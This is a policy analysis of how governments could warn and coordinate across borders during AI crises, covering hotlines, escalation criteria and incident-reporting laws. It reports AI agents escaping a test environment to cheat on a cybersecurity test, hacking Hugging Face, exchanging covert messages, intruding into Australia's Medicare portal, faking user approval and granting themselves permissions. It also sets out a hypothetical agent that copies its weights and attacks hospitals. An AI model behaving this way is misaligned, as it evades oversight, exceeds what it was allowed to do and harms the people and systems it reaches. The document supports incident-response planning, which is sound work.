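# International channels for responding to AI crises: hotlines, technical exchanges, intelligence sharing and Interpol

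## AI crises that cross borders and the channels for handling them

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or threatens serious harm in several countries, their governments need ways to warn one another, find out what happened and act together. They could use four kinds of channel. Hotlines (standing direct links for urgent messages) and back-channels (confidential contacts outside formal diplomacy) connect political leaders and their officials. Technical exchanges connect specialists. Intelligence agencies share secrets with partner agencies, and police forces work together through Interpol, the international police organisation. Governments built most of these channels for older dangers, such as nuclear war, computer viruses and organised crime, and it is unclear how well they would work in an AI crisis.

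### Incident, crisis and loss of control

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, although regulators and databases disagree about whether near misses count, as *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It classifies potential harm separately, as an "AI hazard". A definition that includes near misses is more useful for warning other countries, because warnings help most before harm occurs.

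An AI crisis is an incident so severe or fast-moving that ordinary procedures cannot handle it in time. Whether an incident is a crisis therefore depends partly on who is responding. A failure that one country's hospitals can manage with paper records could be a crisis in a neighbouring country. Governments also classify AI risks differently in advance. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that the British risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that puts slow pressure on society. Officials in Beijing and London could therefore assign the same event to different departments, even before they decide whether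 it is serious enough to tell anyone abroad.

The most extreme case is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is and about what the term means. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collects competing definitions, including one from a US Senate bill that covers an AI system which merely "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The paper suggests three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Something like this scale would be useful on a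 hotline between governments, because an official who reports a loss of control could otherwise mean anything from a minor laboratory failure to human extinction.

### Three causes that call for different responses

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London policy institute Chatham House, groups possible AI crises by cause into malicious use, malfunction and systemic failure. The cause largely determines whom a government needs to talk to.

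Wilkinson and colleagues mention engineered pathogens and deepfake impersonations of national leaders as examples of deliberate misuse. In such cases, investigators have to establish who is responsible, a task known as attribution. They often have good reason to keep the inquiry quiet, because a suspect who hears of it can destroy evidence. If they suspect a foreign state, the police are probably no longer the right people to make contact abroad.

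In a malfunction, an AI system does something that neither its makers nor its users intended. The developer usually knows most about how to stop it, so the urgent job is to get that knowledge to whoever is suffering the damage. Loss of control mostly fits this category, but Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental cases from adversarial ones. An accidental case can arise when automated systems interact too fast for people to step in. Disconnecting the systems ends the trouble, and Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the trading halts on stock exchanges. In adversarial cases, the AI system works against the people trying to stop it, so they need a planned series of increasingly tough measures.

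Another kind of crisis is the failure of systems on which many countries depend. If banks, hospitals and food distributors everywhere rely on a handful of AI providers, a simultaneous failure at those providers would stop them all. A similar failure happened without AI in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. It involved no crime and no runaway program. In such a case, governments want to learn from one another what has failed, when it will be working again and which workaround is safe.

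In the first hours, nobody may know which of these they are facing. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, found an intruder in its systems. It knew that an autonomous system had broken in but did not at first say whose, according to *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library* in The New York Times. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement agencies (The National, 2026). The following week OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had escaped a test environment to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and the OECD's incident monitor attributes the breach to malfunction in its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The suspected crime reported to the police was therefore an experiment gone wrong. If the servers had belonged to a foreign defence ministry, a wrong first guess could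 have done far more damage than the break-in.

### Four channels

The idea of combining these channels for AI crises comes from the Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and colleagues. They mostly discuss politics after a crisis, arguing that a shock may lead governments to accept cooperation they now refuse. In a passage on emergency powers, they recommend that governments prepare to demand data quickly, temporarily restrict operations and activate international channels. In brackets, they list back-channels, exchanges between technical experts, intelligence-sharing arrangements, and joint work through international bodies, of which they name only Interpol.

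The paper lists these channels in one sentence and does not develop the idea. Elsewhere, it gives back-channels and expert contacts a few paragraphs each and suggests rapid-response teams of specialists from allied countries. It does not explain which channel suits which event, or what Interpol would do. The list is also a little oddly placed among emergency powers, since governments need no special power to contact each other, though they may well need one to obtain the information worth sharing from a company.

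*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) urges the United States to work with other countries, including adversaries, on good practice for responding to AI incidents in real time. It does not specify which officials would speak to each other.

Four kinds of public body would handle most of the communication below the level of political leaders. AI security institutes, called safety institutes in some countries, test advanced AI models and study their risks. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) handle cyberattacks and share technical warnings with their counterparts abroad. Intelligence agencies gather secret information about foreign states and other threats, and pass some of it to partners. Police forces investigate crimes and deal with Interpol through the National Central Bureau in each member country.

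| Channel | Who talks to whom | What passes between them | How fast | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and back-channels | Leaders, ministers or officials they trust | Short political messages about what happened and what anyone intended | Minutes to hours | Confidential between the governments |
| Technical exchanges | AI security institutes and CERTs, sometimes with company engineers | How the system behaves, signs of a break-in, ways to stop it | Hours to days | A trusted group at first, often the public later |
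| Intelligence sharing | Intelligence agencies | Secret reports and judgements on who is responsible and what they plan | Hours between close allies; otherwise days, weeks or never | Classified; the supplying agency decides who else may see it |
| Interpol | Police forces, through their National Central Bureaus | Names, accounts, alerts and requests for help with a case | Hours for a message, months for an arrest | Mostly police only; some notices are public |

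The speeds are rough, and they rest on the large assumption that the people involved already know whom to call. Mengesha and colleagues conclude from the Chatham House case studies (the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic) that governments built their response networks during each crisis rather than before it.

### An example: the hospital break-in

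Suppose a company in country A is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own by operating other software. The agent gets around its restrictions, starts running on rented servers in country C, and uses them to break into hospital computers in country B. Doctors lose access to patient records and surgeons postpone operations, but the company doesn't notice until four days later.

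During those four days, country B knows the most about the harm but very little about its cause. Its hospitals can list the affected machines, and its CERT can trace the traffic to an address in C. Nobody in B knows that an AI agent is responsible, let alone whose agent it is. B would naturally suspect a criminal gang or C's government. B also has no power over the servers.

Country C has that power. Its authorities could order the servers shut down, and the firm that rents them out holds the customer's account details, payment record and logs. But the traffic looks like any other customer's, so C doesn't know there is anything to investigate until somebody complains.

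Nobody in country A knows anything until day four. From then on, the people who understand the agent best are the engineers there, who wrote its instructions and can read the test records, but they have not heard about the postponed operations. A's government may not have heard about any of it, because the company has not yet contacted it.

Nobody in the three countries knows whether the agent still depends on a model running on the company's own computers or has copied the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to C. The company can cut the agent off in a minute if it still depends on those computers, but switching off the original model would change nothing if the agent has copied the weights, because whoever has a copy can run the model. Until someone inspects the servers in C, nobody can say whether this is an ordinary malfunction or the beginning of a loss of control.

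Mengesha and colleagues use a similar scenario, in which a model copies itself to rented cloud servers, to show that a single government would have to settle in advance who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom to consult and what legal powers could be used to stop it. Three governments would each have their own answers to these questions.

A similar real case occurred in 2026, though it did little harm. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for health statistics got into a reporting portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government department learned of it by email on 10 September (White, *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI had discovered the intrusion in August and says it was checking the facts in the meantime (ABC News, 2026, *'Extreme concern'*). The agent reached aggregate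 statistics and internal file names, and the company found no sign that it had opened patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long". The email came twelve weeks after the intrusion, so four days is optimistic by comparison.

### What a message is for

Governments in the hospital case might contact one another for four purposes, and a channel that works well for one purpose can work poorly for another.

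The simplest is a warning, which tells another government about a danger it may not have seen or understood. A's first call to B is an example. A warning can be sent before all the facts are known and needs no answer, so it mainly needs to reach someone who is awake and knows what to do with it.

By day four, though, B may believe it is under attack. To clarify intent, A has to convince B that the agent acted against its maker's wishes. An assurance alone is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would give the same one. The message has to come from someone who can speak for A's government, and it helps a great deal if B can check part of it, for instance against the company's logs.

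The country in trouble usually asks for help first. B wants A's engineers to explain how the agent gets in and C to preserve the evidence on the servers. Such requests must be specific to be useful, so B has to reveal to other countries which of its hospital systems are open to attack.

Coordinating containment is the most demanding task because several countries have to act in step. The company in country A cuts off its model, C copies the evidence and takes the servers offline, and B closes the hole in the hospital systems. If C moves a day early, an agent with another copy elsewhere may carry on from there. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before eliminating the threat puts everyone back where they started, so the three governments also need to agree on when to end it.

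Here a good line of communication can be insufficient. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a library of AI crisis scenarios. International joint action and the mobilisation of institutions ranked highest under nearly every rule for setting priorities. When the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, with at most two for each capability, and they treat the ranking as tentative. Still, the pattern fits the hospital case. B might reach C's government within minutes, only to find that the official who answers has no authority to switch off a server.

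## When an AI incident warrants an international alert

A government that learns of an AI incident has to decide whether to tell other governments. The condition an incident must meet before a government alerts others is called an escalation threshold. The International Health Regulations set one for public health (a single case of smallpox is enough), but governments have not agreed on one for AI.

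In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose a test. Their team compared AI laws with the reporting rules for epidemics, finance and cyberattacks, listed 27 considerations that might matter and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor applies the criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means governments need to deal with the incident together. "Alert" means other countries should hear about it, although nothing yet requires joint action. "Discard" means the incident stays a domestic matter.

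### The eight criteria

The assessor first judges whether an AI system was part of the chain of events, and how confident they are in that judgment. If the AI link is doubtful, the assessment continues while investigators look for better evidence, because a warning could come too late to be useful if the assessor waited for proof.

An international scheme could exclude military, defence and national security systems, as the European Union's AI Act does. The team recommends no exclusions, so that severe incidents don't go unnoticed because of who was using the system.

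Three conditions then lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has yet come to harm:

- An AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The weights of a model that would make misuse significantly easier have left the developer's hands, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down the system.

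Stolen model weights show why these conditions should not require harm to have already occurred. The developer may spot the file transfer in its logs within hours, but it cannot see what the thief then does on other computers. The thief can remove the safeguards, make more copies and pass them on, and nobody can recall them. The first victim may turn up months later in another country, with no visible link to the theft. California's law generally requires a death, an injury or property damage before stolen weights count as a reportable incident. By then it may be too late to contain them, and the developer may never learn that the harm occurred.

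The loss-of-control condition is met unless the developer has a *confirmed* ability to intervene, so being unsure is enough to meet it. An escaped agent that nobody has located counts until someone shows that they can stop it.

If none of the three conditions applies, the assessor looks for related incidents. Incidents are related if they share a technical cause (such as the same model or training data) and occur within about 30 days of each other. The period is about 60 days for incidents that share a way of using AI (such as companion chatbots) and about 90 for those that share a behaviour found in several models (such as flattering users). The longer periods allow time for reports about different companies' products to accumulate. The assessor treats related incidents as one and adds up their harm.

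To judge harm severity, the assessor first checks whether the harm belongs to a recognised category, using a list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that ranges from physical injury to damage to democratic norms. The assessor then rates the harm on a five-level scale. A rating of level 4, "severe", in any one category is enough for escalation.

Less severe harm can still qualify if it crosses borders. Confirmed harm in two countries is enough for escalation. If the harm has reached only one country but is still spreading, the assessor asks whether it could spread abroad and whether stopping it requires action there. If both answers are yes, the incident warrants escalation. If the harm could spread abroad but stopping it requires no action there, the incident warrants an alert, or escalation if the harm is irreversible.

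Irreversibility is also a separate criterion, for incidents that have stopped spreading but left permanent damage that will affect other countries. The team divides recovery into four layers: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring society. For each layer, the assessor estimates *D*, the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover, from 0 (everything comes back) to 1 (nothing does). If a system had stopped causing harm but nobody could control it any longer, *D* would be near 0 for the first layer and 1 for the second.

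Nobody knows *D* in the first hours, so the assessor uses the highest value that fits the evidence. The reasoning, which comes from environmental economics, is that a government can revise a high estimate later but may permanently lose options if it starts too low. The team also gives a formula for total damage, *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ, where *C* is the cost to each affected person or organisation, *N* is their number and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal. The formula is only explanatory, and the decision uses the worst-case *D*.

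The last criterion covers near misses. An event that came close to causing severe harm warrants an alert if the same failure could affect other developers' systems or other countries. Otherwise the assessor discards it.

### Ten incidents put to the test

The team walked ten documented incidents through the criteria, then changed details of each to see when the result would flip.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
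|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code to attack infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people, up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Conversations with chatbots damage users' mental health | Escalate | Spread across borders, with deaths |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI-made news and videos | Escalate | Severe harm from the whole cluster |
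| A linked network of more than 280 websites plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Severe harm from the whole cluster |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian police stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
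| Israel's army reportedly uses AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI does not alert police to a user who later carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a traceable cause, such as the hacking campaign, and worked poorly on psychological harm. The severity levels rely on tangible outcomes such as casualties and financial losses, and neither the Grok images nor the chatbot conversations reached Level 4 when the team applied the definitions as written. Both reached Level 3 in several categories at once, but the scale cannot combine categories. It also makes no allowance for children, who appeared in nearly a tenth of the Grok material that one group of investigators recovered. Both cases still qualified for an alert because of the question about borders.

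The team's own scores are also inconsistent. In other parts of its results, it rates the images, taken together, at Level 4 to 5 and the conversations at Level 4. An official on a night shift is unlikely to score incidents more consistently than the team, which wrote the criteria and could apply them without time pressure.

These two cases also show why rules written for single incidents miss cumulative harm. An assessor who examined the Grok images one at a time would find harm to one person, rate it at 2 or 3, and rightly conclude that it did not concern a foreign government. The assessor would reach the same conclusion about each of the next 6,700 images. With chatbots, even the individual cases are unclear. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, roughly half a million people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but nobody can tell whether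 any one of them would have had these problems anyway. An unusual rate across millions of users would be better evidence, but only the company can see it.

Counting the whole pattern creates a new difficulty. This harm is continuous and occurs wherever people use chatbots, so it would always meet the test for cross-border spread. Gomez and Machado therefore want governments to agree on acceptable baselines and escalate when the rate changes by more than a set amount. Banks already handle fraud this way, expecting some losses every month and investigating when losses jump. But a baseline requires regular data from several companies using the same definitions, and so far the companies have published only occasional snapshots using their own definitions.

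The time limits also caused problems. The parts of the Russian campaign came to light over about two years, and if one part surfaces too long after the last, the assessor has to start again with a single incident. The criteria don't let the assessor reopen a lapsed period when new evidence connects older events. The ricin plot showed that the criteria also lack a way to put a case on hold, which an assessor might prefer to discarding it when they suspect AI involvement in a weapons case but can't confirm it.

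The Israeli case produced the oddest result. It was the most severe of the ten, with allegations of mass civilian casualties, but the team discarded it because of a military exclusion that contradicts its own scope criterion. The team now suggests a "refer out" route, in which assessors would pass such incidents to defence officials.

### The cost of too many alerts

Most of these faults cause assessors to miss incidents. The test provides much less evidence about false alarms, because the team picked ten notable cases, seven of which ended in an alert or escalation. How the criteria would perform on a typical week's incidents is unknown.

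The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, logged 1,664 cases of AI loss of control between February and 9 August 2026, including 306 in July, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about the AI talks between China and the United States. Most cases did no real damage. They include agents that faked a user's approval or gave themselves extra permissions. Most governments would have a much narrower meaning of "loss of control" in mind, but a cautious official could easily decide that a developer lacks confirmed control over an agent that grants itself permissions. If officials interpret it that way, the condition for immediate escalation could produce about ten urgent messages a day.

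Sending too many alerts can do as much damage as sending none. Suppose that three of July's 306 cases had really needed action abroad, and that a duty officer in another country had received alerts about all of them. Only about one alert in a hundred would have mattered, so the officer would reasonably have begun to skim. If the officer had then missed one of the three serious alerts, a stricter threshold that wrongly held back one serious case would have done no worse, and it would have spared the officer some 300 messages. The numbers are invented, but the effect is familiar from oversensitive smoke detectors.

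False alarms can also do harm. A hospital may disconnect a system that was working properly, and a government may blame the wrong country.

One of the criteria would probably produce too many alerts, because it calls for escalation whenever harm is confirmed in two countries, however slight the harm. A popular chatbot that gives bad tax advice would soon meet it. The team evidently didn't apply its own rule that literally. It found no cross-border case for escalating the Moltbook incident, which exposed about 35,000 email addresses that almost certainly belonged to people in more than one country. Adding a minimum level of severity to this criterion would fix the problem.

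The right threshold depends on how much harm a needless alert would do compared with a missed one. A needless alert about stolen model weights disturbs a few officials' sleep, while the damage from a missed one may be irreversible. For a rude chatbot, the needless alert does more harm. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for a few rare and dangerous events and a much higher one for everything else, as the conditions for immediate escalation roughly do. It would also help to send alerts that only share information by a slower route that wakes nobody.

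### The hospital break-in, step by step

In the invented hospital case, an AI agent from country A attacks hospitals in country B from servers in country C. For the first three days, B's assessment fails at the first step because nobody there suspects AI, and B's CERT handles the break-in as ordinary cybercrime. The CERT may well warn its counterparts abroad, but it would describe the attacker as a criminal gang.

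On day four the company discovers what its agent has done. There is high confidence that AI caused the break-in, and no exclusion covers hospitals. The company doesn't know whether the agent has copied the model weights to C, so it can't confirm that it can shut the agent down, and the assessor escalates at once. The condition on weights may also apply if the model is capable enough to make misuse much easier. The assessment takes minutes, provided that the company admits what it doesn't know.

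Suppose instead that the company can prove that the agent depended on the company's computers and that it has cut the connection. The assessor finds no related incidents. The hospitals' infrastructure has been damaged, and the postponed operations look like Level 3, "substantial" harm, though a patient's death would probably change that. The harm is no longer spreading, and it has occurred only in B unless the assessor counts the misuse of servers in C. B may have lost some patient records for good, but that loss will not affect other countries.

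Under the remaining criterion, near misses, the incident warrants an alert if the agent came close to shutting down an intensive care unit and agents from other companies could escape in the same way. If the escape depended on a quirk of this company's test environment, the assessor discards the incident.

The same break-in could therefore lead to any of the three results. Which one depends mostly on what the company can prove about its own agent, and two governments applying the criteria in good faith could disagree if only one of them trusts the company.

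### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces began planning to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

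The account of the near-boarding rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). In Huxiu's more dramatic retelling, aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it.

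The people who called off the boarding thus knew in the spring that the intelligence was worthless, but the public didn't find out until September. Huxiu reports that the Pentagon declined to comment and that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said they knew nothing about the matter. If that was true, Beijing had gone months without hearing that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

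The ship incident warrants an alert under the eight criteria. The AI link is clear. None of the conditions for immediate escalation applies, because the chatbot did not help anyone build a weapon, no weights went missing, and no developer lost control of a model. Nobody was harmed, so the criteria of severity, spread and irreversibility are not met either. But the incident was a clear near miss, since an armed boarding on false grounds could have led to shooting between two nuclear powers, and any military whose analysts use chatbots could make the same mistake.

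A military exclusion would reverse that, because the assessor would discard the ship at the second step, just as the team discarded the Israeli targeting systems. Huxiu calls the ship incident the closest an AI error is publicly known to have come to starting an international military conflict, and a scheme that cannot register such a case has a serious gap. Governments are very unlikely to send military secrets through a civilian AI office, so the "refer out" route looks like the more realistic fix, as long as the defence officials who receive the referral have a contact abroad to alert.

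Even a perfect alert threshold would not have prevented the boarding, because until the senior analyst stepped in, the officers involved thought they were dealing with nuclear smuggling and had no reason to consult criteria for AI incidents. A second look at the evidence prevented it, and asking Beijing about the cargo might have done so too. An alert could only have helped other militaries avoid the same error. To send one, Washington would have had to admit the error to the country whose ship it had nearly boarded.

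### AI agents in other people's systems

Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, reports that American AI models have also carried out cyberattacks on digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico, and that their developers were slow to notice. The article, *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026), is about the planned US–China channel for AI incidents. It doesn't name the companies, targets or dates, so readers can't check who knew what, or when. If the attacks did even slight harm in both countries, the rule on cross-border harm calls for escalation. The delay matters more, because nobody can apply a threshold to an incident they haven't noticed.

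Huxiu dates the break-in at Hugging Face to between 8 and 13 July. According to its account, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents built their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 covert messages. About 700 of them got out of the test environment and onto the internet, where they attacked Hugging Face's servers and obtained private data.

At first, neither company could have completed the assessment alone. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in, so it couldn't judge whether their developer still had control. OpenAI could judge that only after it had connected its own agents with the break-in. While any of the 700 agents remained unaccounted for, escalation was the correct result. Once OpenAI could show that it had stopped them all, an alert might have been enough, since other companies test agents in similar environments.

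The Medicare intrusion in Australia, also by an OpenAI agent, strengthens the case for escalation. It came less than 30 days before the Hugging Face attack, so if the same technical flaw caused both, the assessor should have combined them. Two escapes in two countries within a month look much worse than one. But OpenAI did not discover the Australian intrusion until August, after the 30 days had passed, so nobody could have connected the two incidents in July.

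### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

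The criteria keep an incident under consideration when its link to AI is uncertain, and they allow related incidents to count as one. A hasty official could therefore have grouped the grounded flights with the problems at the bank and the intelligence agency because they happened in the same week, and assigned a very high severity to a combined incident that may never have existed. The rule on related incidents guards against this mistake, if officials apply it properly, because it requires the incidents to share a cause.

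The National Security Agency's outage is harder to classify. The US director of national intelligence blamed it on the rush to repair software flaws that AI had found. Taken literally, that puts AI in the chain of events, since an AI system found a flaw, engineers rushed out a repair, and the repair broke something. But an alert about an AI incident would have sent foreign experts looking for a rogue system when they needed the name of the faulty patch. California's law sets a stricter test, requiring that AI "materially contribute" to the harm, and similar wording would probably have kept this outage out of an AI channel.

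## How a warning gets from a company to a foreign government

Companies usually see an AI incident before any government does, because they hold the logs of what their systems did. A foreign government then hears about it only if someone at the company notices the incident, managers decide to report it, officials at home assess the report, and their government decides to tell the other country. American and European reporting rules set a deadline for only one of these steps, the company's report to its home authority.

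### Noticing the incident

A company can watch its own system but often can't see the damage, which may be in another country. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models therefore agree to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and outsiders a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In the invented hospital case, the company in country A could have read about the failures in country B before day four. It would still have had to guess that its own agent was responsible, so good logs would have helped more. According to the code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, such information is often scattered, and companies may overwrite it before they know they need it.

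Engineers may also notice something that their managers prefer not to report. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which worried employees could alert the government but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. California now protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report certain concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The law doesn't list foreign governments, so an engineer who phoned officials in country B could not rely on its protection.

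### The reporting rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out its deadlines. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and following the voluntary code of practice is one way to comply.

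Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* summarises China's emergency guide for generative AI. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) explains China's binding rules on cybersecurity incidents, which also cover some AI incidents.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Telling foreign governments |
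|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, any appropriate authority | No duty; the office may inform the federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty; the office may inform "other governmental entities" |
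| EU, code of practice | Serious harm or disruption that the company's model has caused or probably caused | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, up to 15 for other harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No duty; sharing is possible under confidentiality agreements |
| China, generative AI guide | Incidents in ten categories, graded by severity | Immediately for Level 3 and above; routine reports for the rest | Chinese authorities | No duty |
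| China, cybersecurity rules | Harm to networks or data that also hurts the country, society or the economy | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for state bodies, 4 for other operators | Police and the responsible department, or the cyberspace administration | No duty |

California sets a very high threshold for reporting. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The theft of model weights must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury. (The law's definitions include property damage from stolen weights only for its whistleblower chapter.) A developer would not have to report an AI agent that paralysed a hospital network and caused $900 million in damage, as long as the agent injured nobody and had not deceived the developer.

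Gomez and colleagues point out that the deception rule is the only trigger in the EU AI Act or SB 53 that clearly applies before anyone is harmed. But it requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The 24-hour deadline doesn't help with minor or uncertain cases, because it applies only to incidents that already meet the definition. SB 53 was in force when an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, but it probably did not require a report because the intrusion injured nobody.

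New York uses the same definitions but starts the reporting period earlier. California counts from the day the company discovers a reportable incident, so a slow investigation can postpone the deadline. New York's 72 hours begin no later than when the company has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that such an incident has occurred. The Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so most large American developers will probably have to meet the shorter deadline.

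The EU code covers much more. A company must report serious harm to health, property or the environment, and some violations of fundamental rights, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that reasonable suspicion is also enough for the two-day deadline on critical infrastructure. But that deadline applies only to disruption that is "serious and irreversible", according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP. It may therefore not cover a disruption at a hospital that restores its records after a week.

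The European rules are also still changing. The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Amendments in July 2026 put the AI Office in charge of AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the office will receive serious incident reports under its expanded powers. The rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

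China's cybersecurity rules set by far the shortest deadlines, and these apply to officials as well as operators. If a major incident hits critical infrastructure, the department that receives the operator's report has 30 minutes to pass it to the national authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins concludes that the deadlines cover incidents at all four severity levels, while Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025) applies them only from the second-lowest level up. An outage of critical infrastructure reaches that level after ten minutes.

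This speed may do little for foreign victims. According to Latham & Watkins, the cybersecurity rules cover incidents that harm China's own public interest. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into hospitals abroad but did no damage in China, the company might not have to report it. The AI guide might still apply, but it is only guidance.

### From the home authority to another country

None of these rules requires an authority to warn a foreign government. California's office may send reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, so country B would normally have to wait for the federal government to pass on the warning. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, points out that there is no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. A California official who forwards a report to Washington might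 therefore not know who there would act on it.

New York's wording is looser. The Act doesn't define "governmental entities", and the office may consider the need to coordinate with other agencies "or other entities". This wording might allow a call to a foreign government, although the legislators probably meant American agencies.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators if it has a suitable confidentiality agreement with them. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter argue that the AI Office should go further and use the unique information it will receive about how companies manage risks to work closely with other governments. Without an existing agreement, officials would have to negotiate confidentiality terms during a crisis.

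### A timeline for the hospital case

Suppose the company discovers its agent's role on day four and reports it on the last permitted day. Officials then take three days to assess the report and two more to decide to tell country B, which is outside the EU. Those five days are hypothetical, since neither California nor the EU limits how long these steps may take.

California's law applies only if the incident also meets the law's definition, so suppose a patient was injured because surgeons postponed an operation, and the company learns this on day four. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit best, because the agent broke into hospital computers and may have copied its own weights.

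| Step | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the hospitals | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Company discovers its agent's role | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| Company's deadline to report | Day 19 | Day 9 |
| Officials finish their assessment | Day 22 | Day 12 |
| Country B hears officially | Day 24 | Day 14 |

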